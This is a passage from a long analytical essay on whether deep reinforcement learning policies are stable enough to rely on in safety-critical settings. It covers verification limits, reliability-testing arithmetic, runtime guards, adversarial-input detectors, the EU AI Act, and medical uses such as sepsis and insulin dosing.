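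Network size is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because the range of inputs matters at least as much. The largest network in the 2025 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems change only one pixel. Another set of problems perturbs every pixel of an image by one grey level and uses vision transformers, which the proposers had to shrink to 76,000 parameters or fewer. Reluplex shows the same effect on a single ACAS Xu network. At one input, certifying a perturbation of 0.01 took 6 seconds, and certifying one of 0.1 took about four hours.

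### Where a proof stops applying

A certificate covers only the perturbations that someone specified. A guarantee for changes of one grey level does not cover the brightness changes of 3.1 to 20 grey levels that made Korkmaz's robust policy collapse. That particular gap is fairly easy to fill, because a change in brightness and contrast has only two unknowns, α and β, which a program can treat as extra inputs to the network.

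A moving camera is much harder to describe. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements of about 0.00001 metres and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. The 1.4-degree rotation that ruined the BankHeist policy is 5,600 times larger. The problems also let each pixel vary independently within its own range, so the tool has to cover many pictures that no camera movement could produce.

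Some researchers instead train a second network to generate the pictures. In a task based on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, they join an image generator to the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery. This makes proofs far easier, but the proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, which may leave out conditions such as a wet taxiway at dusk.

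A safety proof also depends on its model of the world. Another problem in the competition uses a network trained to approximate a small drone's equations of motion in place of the equations themselves, because this made the problem simpler to check. A proof of stability therefore applies to the approximation. To apply it to the drone, engineers would also need to bound the approximation error and allow for gusts and worn motors.

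Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and an action's value is 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 1000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and the total rounds to 1002. If the rival action is worth 1001, the policy's choice depends on the order of addition.

Real computers keep more digits, but the problem still occurs. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of a violation, the number of wrong or unsupported answers from the second-placed program rose from 5 to 17. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its proofs are therefore not strictly guaranteed. Rounding is probably the easiest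 of these limits to deal with. Engineers can require the preferred action to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error, and the competition's organisers want programs to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

### Checking a small controller over its whole range

Most of these difficulties come from having thousands of inputs. A controller with two to six inputs may be small enough to check over its entire input range, in which case engineers don't have to guess which perturbations will occur. They can state what the controller should do in each physical situation, and if a tool finds a region where it does something else, they can retrain it or have a run-time guard take over in that region. For such a controller, premise 4 can be false.

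Verification may not finish even on a small network. Property 7 covered the full range of distances, angles and speeds for one ACAS Xu network, and it was the only one of the six single-network properties on which Reluplex timed out. Proving that a policy is correct everywhere also requires knowing the right action everywhere. The ACAS Xu developers had a table to compare with, but engineers often use reinforcement learning because they have no such table.

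Proving a controller correct for every possible reading also doesn't protect against a false reading. If a sensor reports 5,000 feet when the intruder is at 2,000, the controller will still give the advice meant for 5,000 feet. A safety proof can allow for this by including the sensor's error in the model, but only if the maximum error is known. For policies that act on camera images, current proofs cover perturbations far smaller than many ordinary changes in a scene, so premise 4 still largely holds for them.

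## What it takes to rely on a policy

The fifth premise is that safety-critical reliance requires more stability than training and proof can provide.

Someone relies on a policy if they act on its output, or let a machine act on it, without checking each decision. A pharmacist who recalculates every dose a program suggests uses the program without relying on it. If the pharmacist starts approving doses without reading them, they are relying on the program, even if the official procedure still requires a check.

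Trust is an attitude, and people can rely on a system without it, as a nervous passenger relies on an aircraft's autopilot. A good average score does not justify relying on a policy, because it can hide the rare complete failures that matter most in safety-critical work.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most quoted target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours of operation, for civil airliners. The target did not cover software faults, but they consider it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify other risks. The target is also less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

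Suppose a policy has to meet this target alone and makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. The share of decisions that may be catastrophic errors is then

10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

or about one in 36 trillion. Harmless switches, like the one in copy A of the Pong screen, don't count towards this. The figure is also only an average. A camera knocked out of position disturbs every frame until someone notices, so errors can come in long runs, and the hourly rate is the more meaningful number.

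If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in n hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Lowering this bound to the target of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of testing with one copy of the policy, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

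The Atari experiments are nowhere near this scale. Ten episodes without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 26% per episode.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for ordinary programs. They also considered repairing a program after each failure and extrapolating its reliability from the improvement. For one program, their model predicted that meeting a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

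Retraining a policy after each failure is probably worse than repairing a program. One update can change decisions far from the case that prompted it, an effect called policy churn, so hours of testing on the old network are weak evidence about the new one.

### Faster tests and redundant copies

A simulator can speed up testing. If 1,000 computers each run 1,000 times faster than real time, they complete 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is right, including the part that judges each result. A simulator for a learned policy would also have to produce rare conditions about as often as they occur in reality. A billion hours of play on the Atari software, which never rotates the picture, would not have revealed that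 a slight rotation ruins a policy.

Testing is more feasible for systems that make decisions rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. A system with ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years. Someone still has to check whether each answer was correct, which can take much longer than a tenth of a second.

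Redundancy is another possible solution. If two policies each fail on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million, but the second policy adds nothing if they fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption of independence even for programs written by separate teams, because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. Independence is more doubtful still for neural networks, because perturbations computed on one policy often work on another trained for the same game.

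A developer's good record isn't enough either. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts its chance of succeeding next time at 11/12. They found that combining such a record with failure-free testing justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Anyone who needs to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ therefore has to rely on something else, such as a proof, a structure simple enough to analyse, or a guard that limits what the policy can do.

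### Uses with lower targets

Many uses do not need a failure rate anywhere near 10⁻⁹. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and might perform operations that no surgeon could. If one harmful error in 1,000 operations were acceptable, 3,000 operations without a harmful error would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a robot met the target.

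This comparison with people can overrate the policy, because all copies of a frozen policy have the same decision boundaries. An unusual input that makes one copy fail will make them all fail, perhaps in many hospitals on the same day, whereas surgeons' mistakes are more nearly independent. The 3,000 operations would also have to resemble those the robot will perform later.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described accepting a less stringent target as a social and political decision about risk. They preferred accepting such a target to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove. They also said they had never set a single numerical limit for all software, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

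### Relying on a system instead of a network

The main objection to the five-premise argument is that people rely on whole systems, and a policy is only one part. A run-time guard can check or override the policy's commands while the machine operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, recommends such guards because testing and verification before deployment never cover all behaviour.

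*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of guard. A shield rejects an unsafe command or replaces it with a safe one. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible to make it safe. Other systems hand control to a trusted backup when the machine leaves its permitted operating range. The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

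Suppose a learned policy drives a delivery vehicle towards a wall. The vehicle can brake at 2 m/s², so stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres. Every tenth of a second, the guard adds the distance the vehicle would cover under the policy's command to the distance it would then need to stop. It allows the command only if the total is less than the distance to the wall.

1. The vehicle is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. A perturbation makes the policy ask for an acceleration of 1 m/s². In the next tenth of a second the vehicle would cover 0.41 m and reach 4.1 m/s, from which it needs 4.20 m to stop. The total is 4.61 m, so the guard allows the command.
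2. The wall is now 4.60 m away, and the policy asks to accelerate again. The vehicle would cover 0.42 m and then need 4.41 m to stop, or 4.83 m in all. The guard rejects the command and brakes.
3. The vehicle stops after 4.20 m, about 0.4 m from the wall.

The guard works regardless of why the policy chose to accelerate, because every command it allows leaves enough room to brake safely at the next step. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It applies when the guard works out a set of commands that keep the system safe and the fallback available, and the policy can reach the motors only through that set. The chance of an accident then has an upper limit that does not depend on the policy, even if an adversary replaces the policy halfway through. That limit comes from the chance that the guard's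 set contains an unsafe command and the chance that the safety argument for the fallback is wrong.

A guard can also make a target of 10⁻⁹ testable. If the policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the guard independently fails to stop one such command in a million, an accident occurs once in 10⁹ hours. Testers can check the policy's rate in about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, and the guard's in about three million simulated demands. Premise 5 is therefore false for a harm that such a guard covers. With an unstable policy, the vehicle would stop more often than necessary but would not hit the wall more often than the target allows.

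### How guards fail

This arithmetic depends on the policy and the guard failing independently. If a faulty sensor makes both fail together once in 100,000 hours, the accident rate is at least 10⁻⁵ an hour, however good the guard is otherwise. Suppose the vehicle's only distance sensor overestimates distance by 1 m. The guard then allows three accelerations instead of one, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s.

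Wan and colleagues show that no cleverer guard can escape this problem. Take two situations, one in which a command is safe and one in which it is dangerous. Let β be the chance that the guard blocks the command when it is safe, α the chance that it allows it when it is dangerous, and δ the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of readings. The guard allows the safe command with probability 1 − β. Since it sees only the readings, it must allow the dangerous one with a probability of at least 1 − β − δ. Therefore

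α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are identical in both situations, δ is 0, and a guard that allows the dangerous command at most 1% of the time has to block the safe one at least 99% of the time.

A second sensor of a different type can increase δ. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors because copies of a learned component can share the same faults. If engineers know the largest possible error, the guard can also subtract it from every reading, though the vehicle will then stop earlier than it needs to.

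The guard's model of the machine can be wrong too. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the vehicle in the example hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s even with a perfect sensor.

Some guards run a statistical test on each command the policy proposes, rather than calculating which commands are safe. If the test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous commands and the policy can try again after each rejection, Wan and colleagues calculate that a dangerous command has a 40% chance of getting through within ten independent tries and a 92% chance within 50.

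Relying on a policy also requires a safe fallback. A delivery vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Where a safe fallback exists, it limits what the policy may do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a Simplex system can give the policy only as much freedom as the backup's certified safe region allows, and that safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth switching. An attacker who cannot cause a crash may still be able to keep the machine from doing its job by constantly triggering the fallback.

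Finally, someone must be able to describe the danger in a form the guard can check. This is easy when the danger is a wall, but much harder when a Go program lets an opponent surround a ring of its stones, or when a dose of medicine is within the normal range but wrong for the patient.

### Detecting suspicious inputs

Where nobody can state which commands are unsafe, a guard could check the policy's input instead. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen proposed a detector based on how the policy's loss curves around each frame. The loss J is low when the policy strongly prefers its chosen action. The detector takes a small step η based on the signs of the gradient and compares the new loss with a straight-line prediction:

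L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η]

L is negative where the loss curves downwards. An attack searches near one frame for a minimum of its own loss function. It is unlikely to stop where the loss curves steeply downwards, because a small further step would lower it. Ordinary frames do not come from such a search, and L is usually more negative for them. The detector records the mean and spread of L during undisturbed play and flags any frame whose L is too far from the mean. This takes one gradient calculation and two policy evaluations per frame.

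The table shows the share of perturbed frames the detector caught when it was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary frames. In the last column, the attacker knew about the detector and adapted the Carlini–Wagner method to keep L low.

| Game | One-step formula | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic-net | Attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.997 | 0.910 | 0.777 | 0.650 |
| RoadRunner | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.849 |
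| Alien | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.445 |
| Seaquest | 0.995 | 0.723 | 0.687 | 0.381 |
| Boxing | 0.994 | 0.856 | 0.770 | 0.710 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| Robotank | 0.999 | 0.713 | 0.815 | 0.657 |

An attacker who knows how the detector works can evade it much more often, and in Seaquest the detector then misses 62% of perturbed frames. It still does far better than an earlier detector designed for image classifiers, which caught less than 2% under another adaptive attack. The perturbations that were hardest to detect changed the policy's action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their impact, so an attacker willing to accept weaker perturbations might escape detection more often.

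False alarms are a bigger practical problem. At ten decisions a second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 360 false alarms an hour. If an attacker perturbs one frame in 10,000, a million frames contain 100 perturbed ones and about 10,000 false alarms, so 99% of alarms are false even if the detector catches every perturbed frame. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but could then miss attacks that perturb only a few frames at critical moments. Each alarm also has to trigger some action, which again requires a safe fallback.

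The detector looks for traces of an optimised attack. The reasoning behind it gives no reason to expect that it would flag a slipped camera or a change in light, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it only on computed attacks. It would not help against the cyclic adversary used against KataGo, because the program receives that adversary's moves accurately.

### The robustness article of the EU AI Act

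The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is the most general law on the subject. *Article 15*, reproduced on the Commission's website, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this, so they may rely partly on a guard.

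A separate paragraph requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance, and discusses the difficulty of putting them into practice. This article of the Act sets no failure rate or perturbation size, so a developer cannot tell from it whether resisting changes of one grey level is enough or whether a test has to include rotated cameras. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may settle these questions.

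None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Union published in July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation attributes these dates to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

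The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component, a classification that can make a system high-risk. According to its preamble, a system intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. There may well be disputes over how that applies to a learned controller whose mistakes could injure someone.

### An assurance method for reinforcement learning

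Engineers have begun to work out what evidence developers should collect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing method for machine learning to reinforcement learning. Its six stages run from defining the system's safety requirements, through training and independent verification, to deployment. Each stage produces part of a written safety argument, and developers return to an earlier stage if one fails. The verification team writes its own test plan, which the developers do not see.

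In one example, a simulated vehicle has to reach a goal. It must succeed on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 missions from random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
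| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed both general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend revising the training and test plans. They also suggest a shield as a possible later remedy. The example shows why testers should seek out difficult situations instead of relying on random ones.

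The statistical evidence is weaker than the test method. With 1,000 missions, the developers' 60.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be due to chance. The requirement for unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the developers report an average of 15.9 steps, and many missions could still have exceeded 20. None of the tests disturbs the vehicle's sensors. A developer who wanted evidence about decision boundaries would have to add such disturbances to the verification plan, with sizes and frequencies based on conditions where the vehicle will operate.

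## Medicine and biotechnology

In 2024, Korkmaz stated without citing a source that deep neural policies are already in use in biotechnology. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) likewise describes policies as deployed in medical applications. An earlier paper by Korkmaz does cite two medical examples: a 2018 program that labels a surgeon's movements and a 2017 study of adapting radiation doses in lung cancer. Both are research studies, and the 2018 program doesn't choose a treatment.

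Researchers have built many other policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) lists early work on drug design, *Revolutionizing Genomics with Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2023) lists a program that makes data collection with electron microscopes more efficient, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025) lists work on mechanical ventilation and sedation. These lists do not show that hospitals or laboratories rely on such policies.

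Hospitals have deployed sepsis alerts that predict who is ill and leave treatment to clinicians. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent testers found that the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Although this alert is not a treatment policy, it shows that a medical product can spread widely despite performing poorly. Insulin pumps that adjust their own doses are on sale, but the established models mostly use conventional control methods. Among treatment policies, the strongest clinical evidence is for insulin dosing, where a system has been tested in a randomised trial.

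### Sepsis doses learned from hospital records

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a deep Q-network to choose the doses, using the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps, so a patient's treatment involves at most 18 decisions.

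- The state is a list of 47 numbers, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
- The action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses doctors gave.
- The reward is +15 if the patient survives the hospital stay, −15 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step.

Raghu and colleagues estimated the policy's effect without treating anyone with it. They grouped the doctors' decisions by expected return and calculated the death rate in each group to get a curve linking return to mortality. They then estimated the learned policy's return from the records and read the corresponding mortality off the curve. Estimated mortality was 13.9% for the doctors and 11.2% for the best policy. The difference of 2.7 percentage points is the midpoint of the 1.8 to 3.6 point benefit they report.

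As a second check, they compared the recommended doses with the doses doctors gave. For vasopressors, mortality was lowest where the two matched. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A policy that never recommended vasopressors might pass the same check, because doctors mostly reserve these drugs for the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever the dose. For fluids, the policy with the best estimated mortality did badly on this check, because mortality fell as the gap between the doses grew.

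In a companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) gave the network a small reward or penalty at every step, based on organ failure and on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in sepsis. They then grouped patients by degree of organ failure. In the sickest group, which had few records, the policy's doses differed from the doctors', and mortality was not lowest when the doses matched. Raghu and colleagues suggest that doctors should perhaps not rely on the policy for these patients, and they warn that their estimates of its value may be unreliable. The policy is therefore least trustworthy for the sickest patients, who have little margin for a wrong dose.

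Lu and colleagues added to these doubts in 2020, when they retrained such networks and found that the copies disagreed about vasopressor doses. Researchers have continued to report large estimated benefits. For example, *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* mentions a fluid policy estimated to reduce an organ failure score by 23.71%. But *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, still calls for prospective tests, on new patients, before anyone deploys such policies.

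### Why values are least reliable for rare treatments

An agent learning a game can correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it and scoring badly, but a network that learns from hospital records cannot test its estimates this way. If it overrates a large dose that doctors seldom gave to similar patients, the data contain little to correct the error.

Choosing the highest value then makes the problem worse. Suppose all 25 treatments are equally good for a patient. The network's estimates for five common treatments are nearly exact, but its estimates for 20 rare ones have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these 20 estimates will typically be about 1.9 too high, so the policy will almost always recommend a rare treatment. The decision boundaries between rare treatments would be arbitrary, because only the errors separate their values. A network trained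 with another seed would have different errors and could lead to a different dose, which may be part of what Lu and colleagues observed.

The same shortage of data makes it hard to evaluate a finished policy. If a doctor's choice matches the policy's at 60% of steps, independently each time, the two agree on all 18 decisions for only about one patient in 10,000. Raghu and colleagues' test set of 3,580 patients would probably contain no such patient, compared with about 64 if agreement were 80%. Their estimation method partly makes up for the missing matches with predicted values, which are least reliable for the treatments doctors seldom gave.

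### How patient data change without an attacker

Some of a policy's inputs will be wrong or out of date even if nobody tampers with them. Raghu and colleagues filled in missing measurements using values from similar patients and excluded patients who lacked eight or more of the 47 measurements, but a hospital using the policy would still have to treat those patients. Laboratory results can also arrive late. If a nurse draws blood at noon and the result comes back at two o'clock, but the database records it under noon, the policy trains on a result that was not yet available. Devices at two hospitals may also give slightly different readings for the same blood sample.

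Suppose a policy scores a low dose 0.2 higher than a high one, and this lead shrinks by 0.5 for each standard deviation the lactate reading falls. If the measurement is missing and the software fills in a value half a standard deviation too low, the lead shrinks by 0.25 and the policy switches to the high dose, even though the patient's condition is the same.

Sensitivity to input changes is easier to test in a policy with 47 inputs than in one that reads a screen. If the response is linear, the worst perturbation has at most about seven times the effect of a random one of the same size, compared with 168 times for an Atari network. A tester could replay past records, fill in each missing value in several plausible ways, delay some laboratory results and count how often the dose changes. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to judge which changes do harm.

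A policy can also do worse at a hospital it was not trained for. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin policy trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its average dosing error was 0.90 units on held-out patients and 1.90 units on an external group of 649. Clinicians' average error rose much less, from 1.97 to 2.24 units, so the policy's advantage over them shrank from 1.07 to 0.34 units. Some of the policy's extra error may come from differences between the patients rather than unstable decision boundaries.

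Even a low error rate adds up over a course of treatment. If each of 18 dosing decisions over three days has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁸ ≈ 1.8%

or about 18 patients in every 1,000. To bring this down to one patient in 1,000, the policy could make a harmful error in only about one decision in 18,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 54,000 decisions without a harmful error, which is the full treatment of 3,000 patients. Errors caused by a faulty device would not be independent. They would affect fewer patients, but each of those patients might get several wrong doses in a row.

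### Insulin policies in clinical trials

Errors in insulin dosing are easier to correct than errors in sepsis treatment, because staff measure a patient's blood glucose several times a day and can use the effect of one dose to adjust the next. A large overdose can still do lasting harm before anyone corrects it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed a policy called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They first trained a network to predict how a patient's glucose responds to treatment. They then trained the policy on this simulated patient, with a second objective that kept its doses close to those doctors had prescribed. This is a sensible safeguard, since the simulation is unlikely to be accurate for doses doctors rarely used. Its glucose predictions were also imprecise overall, with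 an average error of 2.13 mmol/L in internal tests, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

An expert panel set reference doses for 40 patients. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. Wang and colleagues then treated 16 patients with the policy's help, and their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may be due to ordinary hospital care.

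In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to the system or to senior physicians for five days. The system is very probably RL-DITR or a successor, since several of the researchers are the same and their account of the earlier work matches RL-DITR. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points). The system therefore met the trial's preset criterion for non-inferiority, which allowed it to be up to 6 points worse than the physicians.

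This is good evidence that the system controls glucose about as well as a senior specialist in patients like these, but much weaker evidence about rare harm. None of the 75 patients in the system's group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose), but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as about 4% per five-day stay. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and those having surgery, whose readings might have been further from the training data. Ying and colleagues also did not deliberately disturb the inputs.

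The trial tested the policy together with a physician, who reviewed each recommendation on the morning round. Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommended doses. If one of the other eight would have caused harm, the policy's own rate of harmful errors would be about 0.13%, close to the rate in the sepsis example. The high adoption rate could mean that the doses were almost always right, or that physicians had begun to approve them with little scrutiny, in which case the hospital would already be relying on the policy.

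Human review works best against conspicuous errors. A physician can easily catch a dose that is ten times too large, but not one that is within the normal range and wrong for the patient. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 case study of sepsis decisions, notes that some treatment decisions are better than others even though a clinician may not be able to tell which at the time.

*Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) describes a deep Q-network, still in development, that adjusts insulin doses using data from a continuous glucose monitor. A pump that changed the dose every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to review. If each decision had a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error a day would be 25%. Small doses would leave more time to correct errors, and a separate limit on the total dose could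 add protection, but the limit would also have to allow for a faulty glucose sensor.

### Attacks on a medical questionnaire

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) tested a medical policy against computed perturbations. One network chooses which health question to ask next, and a second uses the answers to predict whether the person will die within four years. Liu trained the system on answers to a US health survey and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen cases that it had classified correctly. The attacks required full knowledge of the networks.

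To keep the altered answers medically plausible, Liu imposed 247 constraints. One required any pregnant person to be a woman aged 15 to 50, and another required a person with diabetes to have raised glucose. When an attack broke a constraint, a program looked for the nearest set of answers that satisfied all 247.

The table shows the share of predictions that each attack changed. The answers were on a scale from −1 to 1, and Liu tried seven limits, from 0.1 to 2.0, on how much an attack could change each answer.

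| Attack | Smallest limit (0.1) | Average over all limits | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step formula | 18% | 33% | 57% |
| Basic iterative method | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| Projected gradient descent | 23% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepFool | 28% | 49% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 28% | 54% | 85% |
| AutoAttack | 37% | 65% | 91% |

The averages that Liu presents as the main result exaggerate the danger. A change of 2.0 can turn any answer into its opposite, and Liu acknowledges that a clinician would easily notice some of the larger changes, such as an age of 60 instead of 20. The first column is more relevant. It shows that a change of 0.1, or 5% of an answer's range, changed 18% to 37% of the predictions. Liu compares a change of this size to a minor measurement error. For a system with only 50 answers, this supports the argument's first premise, that boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs.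 But some of the small changes may be impossible in practice, because a yes-or-no answer can't move 5% of the way from "no" to "yes".

Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible cases, but this means that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and limit passed an initial check. It does not measure how many of the altered patients were realistic. The constraints are also medically questionable. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, although many people that age have higher readings, and people with well-treated diabetes can have normal glucose.

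Liu measured changes in predictions, not harm to patients. Only 4.5% of the people in the survey data died within four years, so at most about 5% of the correctly classified cases were in the high-risk group. Most successful attacks must therefore have made a low-risk person look high-risk. That could lead to unnecessary tests and worry, but it is usually less dangerous than missing a serious illness. It is also unclear who would carry out such an attack, since a patient who wanted a particular result could simply lie. The results would be more relevant to everyday use if Liu had also tested random errors of the same size.

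### Drug design and bioreactors

In drug design, a policy typically builds a molecule step by step, for instance by adding one symbol at a time to a text description of it. A separate model predicts how well the finished molecule will work, and that prediction is the reward. Protein design can work the same way, with amino acids in place of symbols. If a tiny change to the input makes the policy propose a different molecule, the usual result is a failed laboratory test, because chemists test candidates before anyone takes them. If a laboratory normally finds ten working molecules among 100 candidates, and instability spoils a tenth of those ten, it finds nine.

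A more serious weakness is in the model that supplies the reward. The design policy searches for molecules with the highest predicted score, much as an attacker searches for inputs that fool a classifier, so it may find molecules that the model wrongly scores highly. An assay will show that such a molecule does not work. It will miss harms it does not measure, such as a side effect that appears only after months, but drug developers have to run safety studies and clinical trials on every candidate, however it was found. Because of these tests, the second premise, that a changed action does harm, is mostly false for design policies.

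A bioreactor is a tank in which living cells produce a drug or another substance. A policy that controls one might set the feed rate, temperature and oxygen supply, and a bad setting can kill the cells before anyone tests the product. If the policy makes one decision an hour, it would make 336 decisions during a 14-day batch. A 0.1% chance of a ruinous error in each would give a 29% chance of losing the batch. Losing a batch is expensive, but tests on the finished product should keep a spoiled one from reaching patients.

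Bioreactors also suit the safeguards discussed earlier. Conditions often change slowly enough for an operator or a backup controller to step in, engineers can set fixed limits on temperature and acidity, and a controller with few inputs may be small enough to verify. A drifting sensor could still give wrong readings to both the policy and the safeguard monitoring it.

### What medical device regulators ask for

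The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts some software for clinicians from medical device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A Q-network that turns 47 measurements into 25 values gives a doctor little to review, so its developer would probably struggle to meet this condition.

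For software that does count as a device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in December 2024 on updating AI after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the intended changes, their risks, and how it will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This partly addresses the problem of retrained copies, but testing only average performance under such a plan would have missed the disagreement between the networks in Lu and colleagues' study.

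The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices covers more of the evidence a manufacturer should provide, including performance in different patient groups and monitoring after sale. It also treats deliberately altered inputs as a cybersecurity risk. Neither document sets a minimum margin or a standard perturbation size, so manufacturers must justify their own choice of tests.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended. A frozen Q-network recommends the same dose whenever it receives the same numbers, so it can be repeatable even if a slightly different laboratory result would change the dose. The robustness article of the EU's AI Act will address errors and altered inputs more directly once it applies.

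## Finance

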